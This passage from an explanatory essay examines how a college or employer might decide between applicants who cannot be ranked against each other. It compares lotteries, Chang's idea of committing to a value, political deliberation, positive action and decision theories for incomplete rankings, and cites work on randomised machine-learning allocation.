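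B's chance is lower here because of C, who cannot win a place in either lottery. If C withdrew, only two linear extensions would remain, and B's chance would rise to one half. If another scientist applied who ranked just below C and was also unranked against B, B's chance would fall to a quarter. With n scientists who are ranked among themselves but unranked against B, she can stand in any of n + 1 positions, only one of which is ahead of them all, so her chance is 1/(n + 1). A science club could therefore help its best member by persuading weaker members to apply.

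Counting linear extensions makes some sense if a true ranking exists, as Regan believes. Beating C would then be evidence that C+ is strong, just as the winner of a large race is probably faster than the winner of a small one. But C+ beat C by twenty SAT points, which is very little evidence of how she compares with a volunteer. If B and C+ are incomparable, they have no true ranking, so beating C cannot be evidence of one.

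The college could also draw the weight for community at random from the range it accepts, 30% to 70%. B ranks above C+ when the weight is above about 51.6%, so if every weight in the range is equally likely, B wins 46% of the time.

| Lottery for the second place | B's chance | C+'s chance | B's chance if C withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw between those nobody outranks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
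| Draw over linear extensions | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Draw over weights | 46% | 54% | 46% |

Drawing a weight at random from the range removes the effect of C, but it treats all the weights in the range as equally likely, which is a more precise view than the college claimed to have.

### Claims to a place

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends lotteries using a theory of fairness from Broome, the philosopher who treats hard comparisons as vague. On this theory, people have a claim to a good when fairness requires that they receive it, for example because of need or merit. They keep that claim even if someone else receives the good, and a chance of receiving it is the next best thing. Broome concludes that people with stronger claims should have better chances, but that their claims should not completely override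 weaker ones. If one patient has a 0.51 chance of surviving with a kidney and another has a 0.49 chance, giving it to the first for certain ignores the second patient's claim, which is almost as strong.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when some claims are much stronger than others. Someone who would otherwise lose a finger might win a medicine that another person needed to survive. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims win outright and only those near the cut-off enter the draw. Admitting E and drawing lots for the second place follows this pattern.

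However, all three draws above break Broome's second condition, because C has no chance although her claim is only slightly weaker than C+'s. The college could give C a smaller chance than C+ in the draw. B's chance would then have to differ from C's, C+'s or both, even though B is unranked against both. Broome's conditions don't determine what B's chance should be. Jain and colleagues start from a score between 0 and 1 for the strength of each person's claim, but a college with incommensurable values has no such score.

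Their other argument for lotteries, which does not depend on such scores, is that if many organisations use the same system, the same people may lose everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications assessed by one vendor's models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that these tools shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they applied. Suppose B applies to five colleges, and each must choose between her and a scientist like C+. If all five prefer the scientist, B loses every time, but if each holds its own even draw, her chance of losing all five is only 1 in 32.

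Lotteries reduce accuracy when the predictions are informative. Jain and colleagues measured this on records of unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Selecting the quarter with the highest predictions was right 63.3% of the time on average. Drawing lots for half of the places, among people near the cut-off, lowered this by only 0.8%. In a simulation with more than two decision-makers, a similar lottery with a 2% loss reduced the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20%. For B and C+, there might be no loss, because if neither is better, neither result of the draw is a mistake.

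Jain and colleagues write about scarce goods that people compete for. They do not recommend lotteries for criminal trials, where each defendant's case must be judged separately. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) applies randomised selection to peer review and grant funding.

### Random rankings from uncertain predictions

*Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* (Devic, Korolova and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for using chance. Predictions contain small errors, which should not determine who comes first. Devic and colleagues therefore require rankings to be stable, meaning that a slight change in the predictions changes each person's chance of each rank only slightly. A fixed ranking based on the predictions is not stable, because the order suddenly reverses when one candidate's prediction rises past another's.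 They prove that the only stable fixed ranking is one that ignores the predictions.

Their preferred method assigns a candidate to each rank with the predicted probability that the candidate belongs there. If the predictions are individually fair, candidates' chances of getting each rank also satisfy a version of individual fairness.

By this standard, the even draw between B and C+ is a poor lottery. If B's achievement score were 0.59 instead of 0.40, she would still trail C+ at one end of the range of weights, so her chance of winning would be one half. At 0.60, she would lead under every weight and be certain to win. Under the draw over weights, raising her score from 0.59 to 0.60 would increase her chance only from 99.4% to 100%.

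But randomising over uncertain predictions would not always treat B and C+ as unranked. If past committees tended to pick the scientist, a model trained on their decisions could put C+ ahead in about 90% of its random rankings, and the lottery would then usually favour the scientist too.

### A further criterion

The college might instead favour whichever applicant has the greater financial need. Unlike a lottery, this gives the rejected applicant a reason. But if need matters to the college, it arguably should have counted from the start. If the criterion is irrelevant, as alphabetical order is, the rule is no fairer than a lottery, and the same people will lose whenever a college uses it.

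Applying a criterion only to unranked pairs can also produce a circle. Suppose that C has the greatest need, B the next greatest and C+ the least. C+ beats C on merit, C beats B on need, and B beats C+ on need, so nobody beats both of the others. The college could avoid the circle by comparing need only between B and C+, whom nobody outranks on merit, and B would get the place. But if C+, whom B had beaten, then withdrew, C would enter the comparison and beat B on need, so B would lose her place.

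### Human judgement and commitment

A committee can interview applicants and ask for more evidence, which helps if the gap in the ranking comes from missing information. If the committee already has the facts and its values don't settle the matter, returning the file leaves the case undecided. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against trying to fix an algorithm's shortcomings simply by adding a person to the process. Jain and colleagues add that inconsistent human decisions can't replace a lottery, because social biases concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups. This matters more if a classifier abstains more often on members of those groups.

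In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) thinks that people facing a hard choice can do something other than judge. Some reasons, which Chang calls given reasons, come from facts outside the chooser. When these are on a par, the chooser can create a new, "will-based" reason by committing to a feature of one option. Adele, the graduate deciding between a charity and a professorship, could commit to relieving suffering, which might then give her most reason to join the charity. She could also "drift" into one of the jobs without committing to any feature of it, perhaps because it was easier. Chang considers both responses rational.

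In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang allows choosing by coin toss between options that are uncertain, incomparable or vaguely related, but never between options on a par. Chang defends drifting because neither option goes against the given reasons, but the same is true of whichever option a coin selects, so it is hard to see why drifting is better. Wang holds that arbitrary picking is permissible in some hard choices. Even if Chang is right, the prohibition concerns only how the options relate to each other, so a college could have a separate reason for a lottery, such as fairness between people with claims.

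Commitment also works differently when someone else bears the consequences. Adele's commitment shapes her own life, but C+ loses a place because the committee commits to community, and she can reasonably ask why its will should count against her. If the committee commits only after reading the files, it can favour an applicant it likes and call that a commitment. The committee would be easier to trust if it announced before applications opened which value would decide hard cases that year.

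According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang leads a one-year project to build simplified systems that detect hard choices. In recruitment, such a system would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee, which would clarify the values at stake. The committee's answer would also shape the algorithm's later decisions, so a commitment made for one pair of applicants could affect many others. Those applicants would have the same objection as C+ but no chance to put it to the committee.

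Goodman (2021) applies Chang's view to the choice of a fairness rule in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Several common statistical rules usually cannot all hold at once, and Goodman argues that some of them are on a par in fairness. Goodman concludes that people must commit to one, and that leaving this to AI would be "unconscionable". Goodman accepts that people can drift instead of committing, but thinks this is dangerous when the ethical stakes are high.

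Sahlgren and Laitinen reply that calling every such conflict a hard choice rules out the possibility that one answer is right. For instance, fairness might require giving priority to the worst off. Some conflicts between rules arise only because groups differ in their circumstances, and could disappear if those circumstances changed.

### Settling hard choices politically

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) extends Chang's idea from a single chooser to groups. The people a system affects have different interests and unequal power, and may disagree about what the problem is, so Dobbe and colleagues regard hard choices in its design as political. They argue that developers should identify such choices early and create channels through which those people can influence them, instead of choosing on their behalf. The channels should stay open after the system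 is in use. Dobbe and colleagues follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating dissent as feedback that can show a decision needs to change.

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish three common responses to vagueness about what a system should do. People who think a hidden answer exists try to learn it from users' preferences. People who think values are incommensurable often refuse to let the system be built. Others treat the terms as fuzzy and try to make outcomes equitable across groups. Dobbe and colleagues consider each response incomplete and want deliberation to draw on all three.

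The college could, for example, let students, teachers and people from local schools debate the criteria and the range of weights before anyone applies. They might narrow the range for community's weight to between 52% and 70%, which would put B above both Claires, or keep the wider range and vote for a lottery. Either way, C+ could at least see who made the rule and how to challenge it.

Political choice is risky because a powerful group might support whichever weight favours its own children. It is also too slow to settle every pair of applicants, so it is better suited to setting rules for many pairs in advance. It can be combined with commitment, since Sahlgren and Laitinen suggest that a group, like an individual, may be able to create reasons through its collective will.

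### Positive action for roughly equal applicants

Positive action means favouring applicants from an underrepresented group. Sahlgren and Laitinen quote the Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's account of the law, under which an employer may select such an applicant from among people with "roughly the same qualifications". They propose three conditions that a hiring decision must meet to count as positive action at all, whether or not it is justified:

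- The employer first assesses everyone by the same criteria, with the same model and the same threshold.
- The person chosen is good enough for the job in their own right.
- The person chosen is roughly equal to the applicant passed over.

Common methods for reducing bias in algorithms do not meet all three conditions. Separate thresholds or separate models for each group violate the first condition. A third method changes rejections to acceptances for members of the underrepresented group who are close to the threshold. It uses a single model but does not compare two people competing for the same job.

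Whether two applicants count as roughly equal depends on the account of hard comparisons. If they are on a par, the employer may favour the one from the underrepresented group without hiring anyone worse. A commitment to equality could give the employer a will-based reason to do so. If merit comes in bands, two applicants in the same band are exactly equal, and the employer may choose either. Sahlgren and Laitinen also ask whether the law might allow the employer to hire from one band lower. Regan thinks that any two applicants can be ranked. On that view, any boundary for "roughly the same" is arbitrary, and favouring a lower-ranked applicant needs some other justification, such as the value of equity.

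Being unranked is a poor test of having roughly the same qualifications, as the five applicants show. If B belonged to an underrepresented group, a rule based on unranked pairs would let the college choose her over C+, although their records are very different. If C belonged to the group instead, the rule would forbid choosing her over C+, who is better by twenty SAT points, even though their qualifications are the most similar of any two people in the pool. A rule based on bands would allow this choice if both were in the same band. A partial order alone cannot express this permission, because it does not measure how small a difference is.

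### From the improved Claire to Bridget to Claire

When a college considers applicants one after another, a series of permissible choices can leave it with someone worse than it could have had. Suppose it has provisionally given the second place to C+. B and C+ are unranked, so the college may switch to B. B and C are also unranked, so it may then switch to C. It ends up with C, although it could have kept C+, who is better. Peterson's argument that people whose preferences leave some options unranked can lose money relies on the same pattern.

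The college can avoid this by considering everyone at one meeting, where C+'s application rules out C. With rolling admissions, it could refuse to accept anyone worse than a person it has already passed over. If it had replaced C+ with B, it could not then replace B with C. But C would then lose to B because of an earlier decision about someone else, and another college choosing between the same two applicants without that history could admit C.

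Commitment does not prevent the problem. Chang distinguishes it from resolute choice, the decision theorists' term for following a plan that takes past choices into account and binds the chooser in future. Resolute choice protects people from losing money through a series of trades. But a commitment need not depend on the past, and whoever makes it can undo it a moment later. The committee could therefore commit to community when it switched to B, and to achievement when it switched to C.

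A similar difficulty arises between years. If the college chooses B, the volunteer, over C+, the scientist, this year, and next year chooses a scientist over a volunteer with the same records, neither decision is wrong on its own. But next year's volunteer may complain that the college has treated like cases differently. The college could avoid this by treating its first decision as a precedent. Choosing B over C+ for her merits, and standing by that choice, implies that community counts for at least 51.6% of the total, and at any such weight B also outranks C. As precedents accumulate, they narrow the range of weights and fill in the missing rankings. The college becomes consistent by adopting an exchange rate that it originally said its values did not provide.

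### Decision theories for incomplete rankings

Choices under uncertainty raise a further problem for people who cannot rank all their options. Suppose that the college can fill its last place from one of two programmes. A coin toss put B in one and C in the other, but the college doesn't know which is in which. The first programme includes a short course that slightly improves its student's application. If C is in the first programme, the college is choosing between C+ and B, and if B is, between C and a slightly improved B. In both cases the two people are unranked.

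The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield proposed a principle called Link. Under Link, choosers are not required to take either of two options if they are rationally certain that neither will bring about more value than the other. The college is in this position, so it may choose either programme.

But the first programme is better when we compare the chances that each offers. It gives an even chance of an improved B or an improved C, while the second gives an even chance of B or C without the improvement. If the course raises either student's achievement score by 0.02, the first programme has a higher expected total under every weight in the college's range. If the college extends its rule for ranking applicants to expected totals, it must therefore choose the first programme, which contradicts Link.

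Fleisher mentions this conflict when considering how individual fairness might accommodate incommensurable values. Several decision theories allow for incomplete rankings, but Schoenfield, and separately Bales, Cohen and Handfield, have argued that such theories deny plausible principles, including Link, about how expected value relates to actual value. Fleisher thinks deferentialism, which the philosopher Caspar Hare described and rejected, may be an exception. On this view, choosers should defer to the preferences they would have if they knew all the facts. The college may therefore choose either programme, since it would have no preference after seeing the coin. But Fleisher finds it unclear how anyone would use deferentialism to build a similarity metric.

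The drawback of deferentialism is that it lets the college turn down a free improvement, which is easier to see when the choice recurs. Suppose the college faces the same choice two years in a row and the coin lands differently each time. It admits an improved B and an improved C if it chooses the first programme both times, but a B and a C without the improvement if it chooses the second both times, which is clearly worse. A college that sets its admissions policy for many years at once therefore has good reason to choose the first programme, even if neither choice is required in any single year.
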